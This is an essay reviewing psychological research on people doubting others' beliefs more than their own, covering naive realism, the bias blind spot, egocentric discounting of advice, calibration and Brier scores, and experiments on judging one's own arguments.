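# Doubting one's own beliefs as readily as other people's: the evidence, and what calibration requires

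## What it means to doubt others more than oneself, and what calibration measures

People tend to doubt other people's beliefs more readily than their own, sometimes with good reason. When the grounds for doubt are equal, this is a double standard, which we can call "sceptical asymmetry". Psychologists have studied parts of it since the 1970s, and philosophers disagree about how far people should correct for it.

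In *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment* (2006), the psychologist Emily Pronin describes two colleagues who have heard the same facts about a welfare reform bill, which one supports and the other opposes. The supporter believes that this support comes from judging the bill on its merits, and so expects anyone else who looks at it fairly to agree. When the colleague disagrees, the supporter first wonders whether the colleague has missed some information. After ruling that out, the supporter concludes that ideology or self-interest has distorted the colleague's view. Pronin tells only the supporter's side, but the opponent can go through the same steps and reach the same conclusion about the supporter. Each then believes "I am judging this fairly and my colleague is not". These beliefs contradict each other, so at least one is false. Both are false if both colleagues are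 biased, or if neither is and they simply care about different effects of the bill.

### Naive realism

The assumption that drives this case is naive realism, the belief that one sees things as they are, so people who disagree must be uninformed or biased. (Philosophers use the same term for an unrelated theory of perception.) The social psychologists Lee Ross and Andrew Ward gave the idea its standard form in 1995 and 1996, though Ross and Dale Griffin had written of "naive realists" in 1991, and Gustav Ichheiser described the same habit in 1949. In *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder* (2004), Pronin, Gilovich and Ross explain that people are convinced their perceptions match an objective reality, so they expect any reasonable person with the same information to perceive the same thing. When someone doesn't, they attribute the difference to that person's character or to a bias that distorts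 what the person sees. Over physical things, such as room temperature, this leads to little more than quarrels, but in politics it leads people to treat an opposing view as a sign that something is wrong with whoever holds it.

Ross became known for his work on the "fundamental attribution error", the habit of explaining what people do by their character and neglecting their circumstances. He came to think that "the illusion of superior personal objectivity" was more basic, and in *From the Fundamental Attribution Error to the Truly Fundamental Attribution Error and Beyond*, an essay on his career, he called it the truly fundamental error.

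In an early study, *Actual Versus Assumed Differences in Construal* (1995), Robinson, Keltner and colleagues asked 27 pro-choice and 25 pro-life members of campus groups to rate, on a seven-point scale, how far "general political orientation" had shaped their own views on abortion and those of typical partisans on each side. Both groups rated the influence lowest for themselves, higher for their own side and highest for the other side. Pro-life respondents gave ratings of 2.2, 4.4 and 5.1 respectively, and pro-choice respondents gave 3.8, 4.3 and 4.6.

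Ratings like these cannot show who is mistaken, because nobody knows how much politics shaped anyone's view. A second study by Robinson and colleagues compared people's predictions with others' actual judgments. Liberal, conservative and neutral students at Stanford read about a young Black man in New York who was killed by a car while fleeing a group of white pursuers. They rated contested statements about the case and predicted how liberals and conservatives would rate them. Liberals and conservatives differed by about 9 points on a 100-point scale, but each group predicted a gap of about 36, and the neutrals predicted about 41. The samples were small (59 students in all), and Robinson and colleagues concede that some respondents may have pictured a stereotypical partisan when asked about an average one. Still, the neutrals' error suggests that people outside both camps can also exaggerate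 how much ideology shapes others' views.

### Three forms of the asymmetry

"Doubting others more than oneself" can mean at least three things, and researchers measure them differently.

People may rate themselves as less prone to bias than others, a tendency that Pronin, Lin and Ross named the bias blind spot in 2002. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire, which records what people think of themselves. A person who claims to be less biased than average may be right, but the members of a group cannot all be less biased than the group's average.

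People may also test other people's arguments harder than their own. Experimenters measure this by giving people arguments or evidence and recording how hard they look for faults, so participants don't need to have any opinion about their own objectivity. Myside bias is a closely related tendency to find, weigh and test evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. Unlike uneven scrutiny, it can occur without anyone else's argument.

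Finally, people may give other people's estimates too little weight, which psychologists call egocentric discounting. To measure this, researchers ask someone for an estimate, show them another person's, and let them revise their own. The weight of advice is how far they move toward the other estimate as a fraction of the gap between the two, from 0 if they keep their own estimate to 1 if they adopt the other person's.

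Liberman, Minson and colleagues (2011), in *Naïve realism and capturing the “wisdom of dyads”*, measured self-ratings and the discounting of other people's views in the same participants. They put 82 people in pairs and asked each person to answer yes or no on ten issues, such as whether to remove "under God" from the American Pledge of Allegiance. Each participant then estimated what percentage of the participant pool had answered yes, with money at stake for accuracy. Partners exchanged answers and estimates and could revise. They also rated how much each estimate had been influenced by sound considerations and by sources of bias such as wishful thinking. On an index that subtracts the bias rating from the soundness rating, participants gave their own estimates +0.14 and their partners' −0.13. They moved 28.6% of the way towards their partner's estimate, compared with the 50% that equal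 weighting would have produced.

The two measures were only weakly related. Each additional point in the rated objectivity gap went with a drop of about 0.07 in the weight people gave their partner's estimate. The typical weight was about 0.39 and the average gap only about a quarter of a point, so most of the discounting must have some other source. A finding about one form of the asymmetry therefore does not carry over to the others. People can admit they are as biased as anybody and still refuse to change their estimates. They can also average in the estimates of colleagues they consider badly biased, expecting errors in opposite directions to cancel.

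### When unequal doubt is an error

None of the three is a mistake in itself. Another person deserves more doubt if they really are less reliable on the question at hand. Good reasons to think so include having a better record than they do on similar questions, or having evidence they lack. For example, a doctor who has seen a scan has reason to discount the opinion of a colleague who has not. These reasons are good because they would count equally with the roles reversed, so the colleague who has not seen the scan ought to defer.

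For numerical estimates, we can calculate how much doubt a better record justifies. If two people's errors are independent and average zero, the most accurate weighted average of their estimates gives the other person's a weight of a² / (a² + b²), where a is the standard deviation of one's own errors and b is that of the other person's. That weight is a half if the two standard deviations are equal and a fifth if the other person's is twice as large. Moving 28.6% of the way toward a partner's estimate, as Liberman's participants did, would be right if the partner's errors were about 1.6 times as large as one's own.

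Some participants may well have had such a partner, but both members of a pair cannot be in that position. If one ought to move 20% of the way, the other ought to move 80%, because both are looking for the same best number. Across all the pairs, the moves ought to average about 50%, whoever is the better judge. One objection is that each person may know something about their own reliability that the partner cannot see. Evidence on accuracy answers most of this objection. In a second experiment, Liberman and colleagues had 130 Israeli business students estimate their peers' views on eight political questions. The average error was 18.4 percentage points at first and 16.8 after they had seen a partner's estimate and revised as they pleased. Plain averaging would have reduced it to about 15.9, so the extra weight they gave their own estimates made them less accurate than they could have been.

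Other grounds for doubting someone more fail because the other person could cite them too. Every believer can say that a belief is their own. Searching one's thoughts and finding no bias doesn't help either. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross point out that bias mostly works outside awareness, and that people are unimpressed when someone else reports finding no bias in themselves. They call people's trust in their own search the introspection illusion. Disagreement is also a weak ground, since the distance between two views is the same from either side. Yet people think others are more biased the further apart their views are. Liberman and colleagues note the irony that when a large gap arises because two people have different information, the other person's estimate is especially worth having. Having good reasons for a belief does seem to give a person some reason to think that anyone who denies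 it has made a mistake, but philosophers disagree about whether those reasons may count when the belief itself is being challenged.

Even when people clearly doubt others more than themselves, they may be wrong about themselves or about others. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross describe an experiment by Nicholas Epley and David Dunning, who asked students how many flowers they and an average student would buy for a campus charity. The students expected self-interest to sway others much more than themselves. They were about right on the others but wrong about themselves, so they needed to doubt themselves more. In work by Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner, people overestimated how much payment would sway others' decisions to donate blood, so they needed to doubt others less.

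### Credence, calibration and the Brier score

To compare people's records, we need them to put numbers on their beliefs. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) explains that this number describes an internal state, and that there is no "correct" probability in the world to compare it with. A claim given 70% that turns out false may still have deserved its 70%. But if someone gives 70% to ten thousand separate claims and only 25 are true, something is wrong with how they assign probabilities.

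This is a failure of calibration, the match between the probabilities people state and how often their claims are true. When a calibrated person gives claims a 70% probability, about 70% of them are true. To measure calibration, researchers collect many of a person's stated probabilities, group similar ones, and work out what share of the claims in each group were true. Overconfident people state probabilities more extreme than their accuracy justifies, so that, for example, only 70% of the claims they give 90% are true. People can also be overconfident about quantities, stating ranges that are too narrow. In the studies that Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed, ranges that should have missed the true value 2% of the time missed it 20 to 50% of the time.

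The Brier score summarizes a set of such probabilities in a single number. Each claim counts as 1 if it turns out true and 0 if not, and the score is the average squared difference between that value and the stated probability. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* uses this version. The American meteorologist Glenn Brier's original version, in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), adds the squared differences for "rain" and "no rain", so for yes-or-no questions it is exactly twice as large.

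Take ten claims, each of which a person gives 90%, and let seven be true.

- Each true claim costs (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and the seven together cost 0.07.
- Each false claim costs (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, and the three together cost 2.43.
- The total is 2.50, which over ten claims gives a Brier score of 0.25.

Someone who claimed to know nothing and said 50% every time would also have scored 0.25, because a 50% answer scores 0.25 whether the claim is true or false. This person was right seven times in ten, so saying 70% each time would have scored a better 0.21.

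Ten claims are not much evidence, though. A perfectly calibrated person who gave 90% to ten independent claims would get three or more wrong about 7% of the time by chance. If only seventy out of a hundred such claims were true, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

Brier wanted a score that nobody could improve by stating something other than what they believed, and his score has that property. If a person believes a claim to degree p and states s, the score they should expect is (s − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest when s equals p. Similar algebra splits the score for a finished record into two parts, as *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) shows step by step. If a share q of the claims given probability p come true, those claims score (p − q)² + q(1 − q) on average. The first part is miscalibration, which in the example is (0.9 − 0.7)², or 0.04. The second part,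 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, would remain even if the person had stated 70%. Someone who says 50% gets the same score as someone who says 90%, because both figures are equally far from 70%.

A person who uses several different probabilities can score better than 0.21 by giving higher probabilities to the claims that turn out true. Resolution is how well a person's probabilities separate the things that happen from the things that do not. Over a whole record, the Brier score equals miscalibration, minus resolution, plus a term for how uncertain the questions were. In each row below, 70% of the claims are true.

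| Stated probabilities | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for every claim | 0.04 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 50% for every claim | 0.04 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 70% for every claim | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 90% for half the claims (nine in ten true), 50% for the rest (five in ten true) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 |

The person in the third row is perfectly calibrated but tells a listener nothing about which claims to believe. A forecaster who announces the long-run frequency of rain every morning is also calibrated but, in the words of *Calibration in Context* (2026), "does not discriminate at all", so nobody can use the forecast to decide which day to carry an umbrella. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) adds that more informative probabilities are harder to keep calibrated. Brier's example of ten real forecasts,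 with rain on three of the days, shows how much resolution can improve a score. On his doubled scale, saying 30% every day would have scored 0.42, while the forecaster scored a better 0.19. On the scale used above, those scores are 0.21 and about 0.10.

These calculations use only stated probabilities and outcomes, so it doesn't matter whose beliefs they are, how sincere the believer was, or how fair their reasoning felt to them. If only 70% of the claims that the supporter of the welfare bill made with 90% confidence have come true, then both the supporter and the colleague should treat the supporter's next "90%" as roughly 70%. If the colleague has the same record, their records give neither of them a reason to doubt the other more than themselves.

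The uncertainty term depends on the questions, so the colleagues would have to answer the same ones for their scores to be comparable. Where it rains on 2% of days, anyone can score about 0.02 by forecasting a 2% chance every morning, and that does not make them a better judge than a forecaster somewhere wetter who scores 0.15. The questions would also need answers that both colleagues accept, such as whether the bill will raise employment among claimants within two years. They couldn't score their views on whether the bill is fair, because that question has no outcome to record as 1 or 0.

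## Surveys and laboratory studies of how people rate their own bias

In most research on sceptical asymmetry, psychologists have asked people how prone they are to a bias and how prone other people are, then measured the gap between the two answers. These studies don't check anyone's past judgements against outcomes. The surveys are quick, and they can cover views that no outcome will ever settle.

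### The surveys of 2002

For *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Pronin, Lin and Ross gave 24 Stanford students descriptions of eight documented biases. These included the self-serving bias (taking credit for success and blaming circumstances for failure), the halo effect (judging attractive people to be nicer or more capable than they are) and reactive devaluation (thinking less of a proposal because the other side made it). The descriptions used the words "effect" or "tendency" instead of "bias". The students rated how much they and the average American showed each one, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 9 (strongly). They gave themselves 5.31 on average and the average American 6.75, and rated themselves lower on all eight.

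Stanford students may well be less biased than the average American, so Pronin and colleagues asked 30 students in the next year's class to compare themselves with their average classmate. The students gave themselves 5.05 and their classmates 5.85. A class cannot be less biased than its own average, so some of these ratings must have been wrong. The gap was 0.80 points, compared with 1.44 before, and was statistically significant for only four of the eight biases.

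The same class rated three failings that people can hardly overlook in themselves: procrastination, fear of public speaking, and the planning fallacy (underestimating how long a task will take). The students gave themselves 5.68 on these and their classmates 5.05. Chance could explain that reversal, but it probably doesn't explain the contrast with the other eight. Pronin and colleagues think the difference arises because some failings are easier to notice in oneself than others. People know when they are putting off an essay, and a missed deadline shows them that their estimate was wrong, but they get no such signal when they have marked an attractive candidate too generously.

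They tested this idea on 76 travellers at San Francisco's main airport, using a longer list of biases. Six psychology students had rated how easily people notice each bias and how badly it reflects on them. The travellers rated themselves 0.53 points less prone than the average traveller to the biases that are hard to notice, but only 0.04 points less prone to the easily noticed ones. However, the gap depended just as much on how badly a bias reflects on a person. It was 0.61 points for the biases that reflect badly and −0.05 for the others.

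The two explanations are hard to separate because most of the biases people failed to notice in themselves were also embarrassing. Pronin and colleagues argue that people who notice a shameful fault of their own try to get rid of it and, if they fail, come to see it as common and forgivable. The faults that stay shameful are then the ones people don't notice in themselves. This is plausible, but the survey did not test it, and a wish to look good would produce similar results.

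### Denying a bias just after showing it

Pronin and colleagues then tested whether people would admit to a bias they had just shown. They had 91 Stanford students rate themselves against other Stanford students on six traits, such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average overall. The students then read that 70–80% of people rate themselves better than average, and said how they thought the most accurate and objective measures available would rate them. Only 19 of the 79 (24%) thought such measures would rate them less favorably than they had rated themselves. Another 63% thought their ratings were accurate, and 13% thought they had been too modest.

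Some of the 79 really were better than average, so we can't conclude that the other 76% were all fooling themselves. Pronin and colleagues allow that as many as 46 might have been better than average, which is half of all the students in the study. At least 33 of the 79, or 42%, had therefore overrated themselves, but only 24% said so. This means that at least 14 of the 60 who stood by their ratings or wanted to raise them were wrong. The study shows that some people deny the bias after showing it, but we can't tell from it whether they were a small minority or most of the group.

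In the last study, the experimenter created the bias, so its cause was known. Twenty pairs of students who did not know each other took a supposed test of social intelligence, in which they matched photographs to self-descriptions. The experimenter then gave out false scores at random, telling one member of each pair that they had scored 14 out of 18, at the 80th percentile, and the other that they had scored 6, at the 30th. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the high scorer rated the test as more valid than the low scorer did. In those pairs, the average rating on a seven-point scale was 4.53 among high scorers and 2.13 among low scorers.

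The students next read about people's tendency to think better of tests they do well on. They then saw both scores and both ratings, and judged how much each person's score had influenced that person's rating. They put the influence on their partner at 4.30 and on themselves at 3.57. When the question referred to a "self-protective" tendency, the gap was smaller, at 4.07 against 3.67, and could be due to chance.

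Almost all of the gap came from the high scorers, who rated their partner's bias at 5.00 and their own at 3.67. Low scorers gave ratings of 3.60 and 3.40. The high scorers may have been right that their partners were more biased, because the low scorers' validity ratings were much further from the middle of the scale and their scores may have swayed them more. The experiment had no group that rated the test without receiving a score, so it couldn't show how far each side had moved. Pronin and colleagues also regret that nobody judged a partner who had the same score and gave the same rating, which would have shown whether people see bias in others but not in themselves when both have behaved identically.

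### Larger samples

These studies had samples of 24 to 91 people, so they could easily have missed small effects or exaggerated large ones. In *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings* (2021), Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues repeated the class survey with 969 people in Hong Kong and the United States, and published their plans before collecting data. They used the same nine-point scale, eight biases and three noticeable failings.

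| Participants | Biases: self | Biases: others | Noticeable failings: self | Noticeable failings: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 Stanford students (2002) | 5.05 | 5.85 | 5.68 | 5.05 |
| 45 Hong Kong students | 5.60 | 6.35 | 6.20 | 6.49 |
| 303 Americans online | 4.64 | 5.78 | 5.35 | 5.87 |
| 621 Americans online | 4.69 | 6.48 | 5.52 | 6.25 |

The gap for biases appeared in every sample, even among the Hong Kong students, who were taking a course that covered biases in judgment. The pooled effect size (d) was 1.00, meaning the gap was as large as the spread in people's scores. Psychologists usually call a d above 0.8 large.

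The exception for noticeable failings held up less well. People in both large American samples rated themselves less prone than others even to failings such as procrastination (pooled d of 0.34), so the 2002 survey was probably too small to detect the difference. The explanation for the exception held up better. In all four samples, people rated themselves 0.6 to 0.8 points more prone to the noticeable failings than to the hidden biases. If the noticeable failings were simply more common, people should also have rated others more prone to them, but in the three newer samples ratings of others differed by less than a quarter of a point in either direction. How easy a fault is to notice seems to matter a good deal for how people rate themselves and little for how they rate others.

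Chandrashekar and colleagues also repeated the study about admitting to a bias. After reading about the better-than-average effect, 9 of 43 Hong Kong students (21%) and 109 of 621 Americans (18%) said objective measures would rate them less favourably than they had rated themselves. These figures include people who had not rated themselves above average and so had nothing to admit.

### A scale for individuals, and what high scorers do

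In *Bias Blind Spot*, Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues (2015) built a questionnaire to measure the gap in individuals rather than groups. It describes 14 biases and asks respondents to rate, from 1 to 7, how prone they and the average American are to each. A person's score is the average difference between the two ratings, and a positive score means they consider themselves less biased. People who claimed to be less prone than others to one bias tended to claim the same for the rest. When 83 people retook the test eight days later, their new scores correlated at 0.80 with their old ones.

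The average among 661 Americans was 1.48. About 85% of them scored reliably above zero, and only one person scored reliably below it. But the size of the gap depends heavily on who the "other person" is. In *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022) gave the same items to 653 Canadians and Americans, asking about "the average survey respondent" instead of the average American, and found a gap of only 0.53 points (d = 0.45). The two samples came from different online panels, which may account for some of the difference. But the gap was also smaller in the 2002 surveys when Stanford students compared themselves with classmates. People seem to think worse of a distant, abstract public than of people more like themselves.

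Scopelliti and colleagues also tested whether the score predicts behaviour. In one study, 178 people guessed the weights of 30 household objects from pictures and dimensions. After each guess, they saw what they believed was another participant's guess and could revise their own. People with low blind-spot scores (one standard deviation below average) moved 22% of the way toward the other guess, and people with high scores (one standard deviation above) moved 16%. High scorers were also more likely to ignore the advice altogether. The score therefore predicted how much people listened to others, but only slightly, and even low scorers moved much less than the 50% that equal weighting would have required.

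In the other study, 297 people filled in the questionnaire and then read an article either explaining the fundamental attribution error and how to avoid it or discussing trust. They then answered nine questions designed to bring out the error. The training cut errors by about 30% on average, but the benefit shrank as blind-spot scores rose and was no longer statistically significant above a score of 2.55. Scopelliti and colleagues conclude that people who think themselves unusually unbiased may resist being corrected.

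Their regression figures allow another reading. Among people who had not read about the error, each extra point on the blind-spot scale went with about 14% fewer errors, while among those who had, the number of errors was about the same whatever the score. High scorers may have gained less from the training because they were making fewer mistakes to begin with. If so, their good opinion of themselves was partly justified, at least for this error.

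### Children, ecologists and forensic examiners

The habit starts early. By about seven, children understand that someone might pick a friend as the winner of a contest because of the friendship. Elashi and Mills (2015), in *Developing the Bias Blind Spot*, read 7- to 10-year-olds short stories about this kind of bias and about neutral behaviour, such as liking to get gifts when it isn't one's birthday. The children rated how much they and another child were like that, on a three-point scale from "not at all" to "a lot". They marked their answers behind a cardboard screen, hidden from the experimenter.

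In the first experiment, 40 children compared themselves with a named child shown in a drawing, Paige or Paul. They rated the other child 0.23 points more biased than themselves, and showed no gap for the neutral behaviour. In the second, 47 children compared themselves with "a regular kid". The gap was 0.63 points for biased behaviour and 0.20 for neutral behaviour. As with adults, the gap for biased behaviour was wider when the other person was not a specific individual, but Elashi and Mills had also reworded the questions for the second experiment to ask what children do rather than what they are like.

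Age differences varied between the two experiments. In the first, 9- and 10-year-olds admitted to less bias than 7- and 8-year-olds, but both groups rated the other child about the same. In the second, the older children judged other children more harshly (2.33 against 2.04), but the groups did not differ in how they rated themselves. Elashi and Mills emphasize the second result and conclude that children grow more sceptical of others as they get older, but this finding is tentative because each age group had about twenty children.

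Scientific training does not remove the gap either. Zvereva and Kozlov (2021), in *Biases in ecological research*, surveyed ecologists in 40 countries, and 301 of them rated how strongly biases affect research. About a fifth called the effect on their own studies negligible, seven times the share who said so of other studies in their field. The gap was about twice as large in men as in women, and twice as large in senior scientists as in early-career ones. Senior scientists were also more likely to say they were "very well" aware of biases, though they could identify fewer kinds.

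Some of these ecologists may have been right about their own work. Of the 779 people who opened the survey, 471 never submitted answers, and Zvereva and Kozlov expect that those who did cared more about bias than most ecologists. Three-quarters of the respondents said they planned measures against it. By contrast, an earlier review they cite looked at ecology, evolution and behaviour studies in which researchers' expectations could have affected the results, and found that only 13% were done blind, meaning that the researchers did not know which samples had received which treatment.

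However, taking care is not enough by itself. Zvereva and Kozlov describe an earlier study by Kozlov and others in which researchers estimated insect damage to plants at different sites. Their estimates were much higher when they knew which site a sample came from and tried to be unbiased than when they worked blind. If asked whether they had been fair, the researchers would presumably have said, truthfully, that they had tried hard to be.

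Forensic examiners, whose judgments courts rely on, have the same blind spot. Mandel and colleagues cite surveys by Kukucka and others (2017) and Zappala and others (2018) in which examiners regarded bias as a problem among other examiners but saw much less of it in their own decisions. Chandrashekar and colleagues cite a similar finding that doctors think gifts from drug companies strongly affect their colleagues' judgment but not their own. Professionals who hold both views may support safeguards for everybody else but see no need to use them themselves.

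### Introspection as an explanation

Pronin and colleagues trace the gap to the introspection illusion. People search their own thoughts for bias and find none, but they cannot search other people's thoughts, so they judge others by their behavior and by what they know about people in general. This would also explain why people admit to procrastination, which they can notice in themselves.

In *Valuing Thoughts, Ignoring Behavior* (2007), Pronin and Matthew Kugler tested whether people use different evidence to judge their own bias than to judge other people's. Participants read descriptions of biases and judged how prone either they or particular Harvard students were to them. They also reported how far they had tried to find the person's thoughts and motives behind the tendency, and how far they had considered whether the description fitted the way people generally behave. Those judging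 themselves relied more on looking inward, and those judging others relied more on general behaviour.

Mandel and colleagues put the same questions to 404 people in a second experiment and found a weaker pattern. On a seven-point scale, people rated their reliance on general behaviour at 4.80 and on looking inside the person's head at 4.35 when judging others, and at 4.67 and 4.38 when judging themselves. They reported relying somewhat less on general behaviour for themselves, as the theory predicts, but they did not favour introspection over it. The difference between the methods a person used for themselves and for others explained only about 1% of the variation in the size of their blind spot.

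Both studies rely on people's own accounts of how they reached a judgment, so neither result is decisive. If the theory is right, people observe their own mental processes poorly, so they may also misreport which method they used. Experiments that control what evidence people see would test the theory better than self-reports do.

Scopelliti and colleagues offer indirect support. They asked 156 people to rate their ability relative to others on two easy tasks (using a computer mouse, copying and pasting text) and two hard ones (programming a computer, juggling). If people claimed to be unbiased out of vanity, those with the largest blind spots should also have considered themselves better than average at all four. Instead, people with higher blind-spot scores placed themselves higher on the easy tasks and lower on the hard ones. They seem to have considered how well they did each task and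 forgotten that nearly everyone can use a mouse and hardly anyone can juggle. The effects were small, but vanity cannot explain the lower ratings on the hard tasks.

Hansen, Gerbasi and colleagues reported in 2014 that people claim to be objective even after knowingly using a biased method. This doesn't fit well with the simplest version of the introspection account, in which people overlook their bias only because it is hidden from them. The account can explain the finding only if people also trust their sense of having judged fairly when they have plain evidence against it. If so, telling people that a method is biased will not be enough to make them doubt the conclusions they reach with it.

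### Whether the surveys create the gap

Mandel and colleagues compared the introspection account with two others. The "cognitive sophistication" hypothesis is that people with larger blind spots really are less biased, so their ratings are roughly right. The "conversational processes" hypothesis, which they introduced, is that the surveys produce much of the gap.

Participants in these surveys first read that psychologists have found that people behave in a certain way, then rate how much the average person does so. They can reasonably assume that the experimenters are telling the truth and mention the finding for a reason, so they rate the average person as fairly prone to the behavior. The finding implies less clearly how prone they are themselves. Someone who learns that people generally pay too much for car insurance has good reason to think that the average driver overpays, but may remember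 shopping around last month. Participants could therefore rate themselves differently from the average person without having any illusion about themselves.

Mandel and colleagues reasoned that, if this is right, ratings of others should mostly fall above the middle of the scale and vary little from person to person, because everybody has read the same description. Self-ratings should be more spread out. They found both patterns in both experiments. In the first, 74% of participants rated the average respondent above the midpoint, and 50% rated themselves above it. In the second, the figures were 78% and 62%. Self-ratings varied more than ratings of others for every bias.

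These results fit the hypothesis, but they would also occur without it. Self-ratings should vary more on any theory, because participants who rate themselves are each rating a different person, while those who rate "the average respondent" are all rating the same target. And if people believe, for whatever reason, that others are more biased than they are, they will rate others above the midpoint more often than themselves. Mandel and colleagues did not run the decisive experiment, in which some participants would read that a tendency is common, some that it is rare, and others nothing about how common it is.

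Mandel and colleagues also point out that the 24 students in the first 2002 survey rated one of their parents as less biased than the average American and about as biased as themselves. The conversational account predicts this because a remark about people in general gives no specific information about one's parent. But loyalty to one's family, the explanation Pronin and colleagues gave, would also explain it.

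The wording of the questionnaire allows a rough test of whether participants were repeating what they had read. Seven of Scopelliti's fourteen descriptions attribute a tendency to "some people", and seven attribute it to people in general, in one case to "everyone from doctors to taxi drivers". If the descriptions drove the answers, the general ones should produce clearly larger gaps. In Scopelliti's first sample of 172 people, the published figures for each item give an average gap of 1.41 points for the "some people" items and 1.45 for the general ones. In Mandel's sample of 653, the averages were 0.49 and 0.55. The two groups of items cover different biases, and even "some people" may suggest that a tendency is common, but there is little sign that the descriptions drove the answers.

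Better evidence comes from studies that don't describe a bias to participants. Wang and Jeon (2020), in *Bias in bias recognition*, gave 1,014 Americans 16 everyday scenarios in which an earlier belief might influence a judgment. In one, a professor who likes a job candidate has to evaluate the candidate's publication record, which is average. Half the participants predicted what they would do as the professor, and the other half predicted what "Nancy" would do. Scores could range from −4 to +4, and a positive score meant that the judgment would follow the earlier belief. People expected others to be swayed a little (0.26) and themselves hardly at all (0.02). The difference is very small for a scale of this length, but the effect size (0.43) is similar to Mandel's because most people's scores were close to zero.

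The gap was larger among people who believed more strongly that this bias is widespread. That result partly supports Mandel's reasoning. People seem to apply their beliefs about human nature to others and exempt themselves, whether they learned those beliefs from the experimenter or elsewhere. But if they already held those beliefs before the study, the asymmetry will also occur outside the laboratory.

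In a later study by Wang and Jeon, people made predictions about themselves and others side by side, and the gap disappeared. Something similar happened with a related belief, that one is less predictable than other people. Pronin and Kugler (2010) reported this belief as evidence that people think they have more free will than others do. American students in their research judged their own decisions and life events harder to predict than those of people close to them, such as a roommate, and the difference was very large (d of about 1.1). Chandrashekar, Permut and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment three times in *Do People Believe They Are Less Predictable Than Others?*

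In all three studies, participants rated how predictable certain past and future events were, such as which university someone had chosen and whom they would marry. Among 47 Hong Kong students, those rating themselves averaged 3.63 out of 7, and those rating someone close to them averaged 4.34. Among 126 American students, the difference was smaller, 4.25 against 4.57, and barely significant on the more lenient of the usual tests. In the third study, with 858 Americans, the gap appeared when people rated only themselves or only another person, but not when they rated both.

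The conversational account cannot explain the gap, because nobody in these studies read that people in general are predictable. Chandrashekar and colleagues take the gap's disappearance as a sign that people don't think of the comparison until someone prompts them, not that they cling to a flattering belief about themselves.

Direct comparison seems to remove the asymmetry in scenarios and in ratings of predictability, but not in the blind-spot surveys, where people rate themselves on a bias that psychologists have just described. Most of these surveys ask people to rate themselves and others one after the other, and they still show a gap. When Mandel and colleagues separated the two ratings with other tasks in their second experiment, the gap was about the same size (d = 0.40) as when they had asked for both together. One possible explanation is the conversational account, since only the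 surveys describe the bias to people. Another is that the surveys ask people outright whether they have a fault, which may make them defensive, while the scenarios only ask what they would do.

The studies also differ in whom participants compare themselves with. The scenarios use a named individual, the predictability studies use a friend or roommate, and most of the surveys use an average stranger. Mandel and colleagues suggest asking about particular people whom participants know well or slightly. This would also make the surveys more like ordinary disagreements, in which the person one doubts is usually a colleague, a relative or a political opponent.

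### Comparing ratings with actual bias

Even a perfectly designed survey wouldn't establish who is mistaken, or whether they are mistaken about themselves or about others. A person who scores 2 on Scopelliti's scale could be an unusually careful thinker or an unusually complacent one, and the score alone isn't enough to determine which.

To check people's ratings of their own bias, researchers have to measure the bias itself. In their second experiment, Mandel and colleagues tested six biases, using tasks that each had two versions. The versions differed only in a detail that should not affect the answer, such as an arbitrary number that people saw before making an estimate. Participants saw one version, chosen at random, and the difference between the two groups' answers measured the strength of the bias. All six biases appeared. Anchoring, the influence of an arbitrary number on an estimate,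 had one of the largest effects, with average estimates of about 190 in one version and 845 in the other. Yet participants thought both themselves and others less prone to anchoring than to any of the other five biases.

Based on these tasks, Mandel and colleagues reject the sophistication hypothesis, the idea that people with larger blind spots really are less biased. For five of the six biases, they detected no link between a person's blind spot for a bias and how much it affected their answers. The exception was the halo effect, where people with larger blind spots did show less bias. People with higher ability scores had somewhat larger blind spots, but differences in actual bias did not account for this.

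However, each person answered only one version of one task per bias, so the test could not measure how biased any one person was, only whether the two versions affected high and low scorers differently. Such differences are hard to detect with 404 people, and the test could have missed a modest link. The control group in Scopelliti's training study answered nine questions about a single error, which gives a more reliable measure of each person. In that group, people with larger blind spots made fewer mistakes.

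A better study would measure the same bias many times in each person, ask them to predict their own result and a named partner's, and compare both predictions with the actual results. It could then separate people who are wrong about themselves from people who are wrong about others, and identify those who were right to think themselves less biased than their partner.

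## Experiments on judging one's own arguments and other people's

People may be harder on other people's arguments because those arguments are worse. To test for a double standard, an experimenter therefore has to get people to judge the same argument twice, once as their own and once as somebody else's.

### One's own argument under a stranger's name

Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, tested how people judge their own arguments and other people's by using a trick from research on "choice blindness". In that research, experimenters secretly swap a person's choice for a different one, and many people fail to notice and then defend the choice they never made.

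The researchers recruited 237 Americans online and gave them five short logic problems, each with one unstated premise. For example, if a shop sells apples and none of them are organic, then some of the fruit it sells is not organic. The unstated premise is that apples are fruit. A tempting wrong answer is that none of the fruit is organic.

1. Participants chose one of five answers to each problem and wrote an explanation of their choice.
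2. They saw all five problems again. Each came with a reminder of their own answer, plus a different answer and an argument for it, supposedly from another participant. They could change their answer if they wished.
3. For four of the problems the reminder was accurate, and the researchers had written the other argument themselves.
4. For the remaining problem the reminder was false. If a participant had answered wrongly, the researchers credited them with the right answer, and if they had answered rightly, with the most common wrong one. The "other participant's" answer and argument were the ones they had written themselves a few minutes earlier.

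Finally, the researchers described the trick and asked participants if they had noticed it. The main analysis covers the 108 people who said they had not and who chose one of the two answers offered. Of these, 60 (56%) rejected their own argument and kept the answer that the researchers had falsely credited to them. Participants were also fairly good at telling which arguments to reject, rejecting 66% of their arguments for wrong answers (42 of 64) and 41% of those for right answers (18 of 44).

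This scrutiny raised the group's number of correct answers from 44 to 68, but it also left 18 people who had solved the problem correctly with a wrong answer that they believed was their own.

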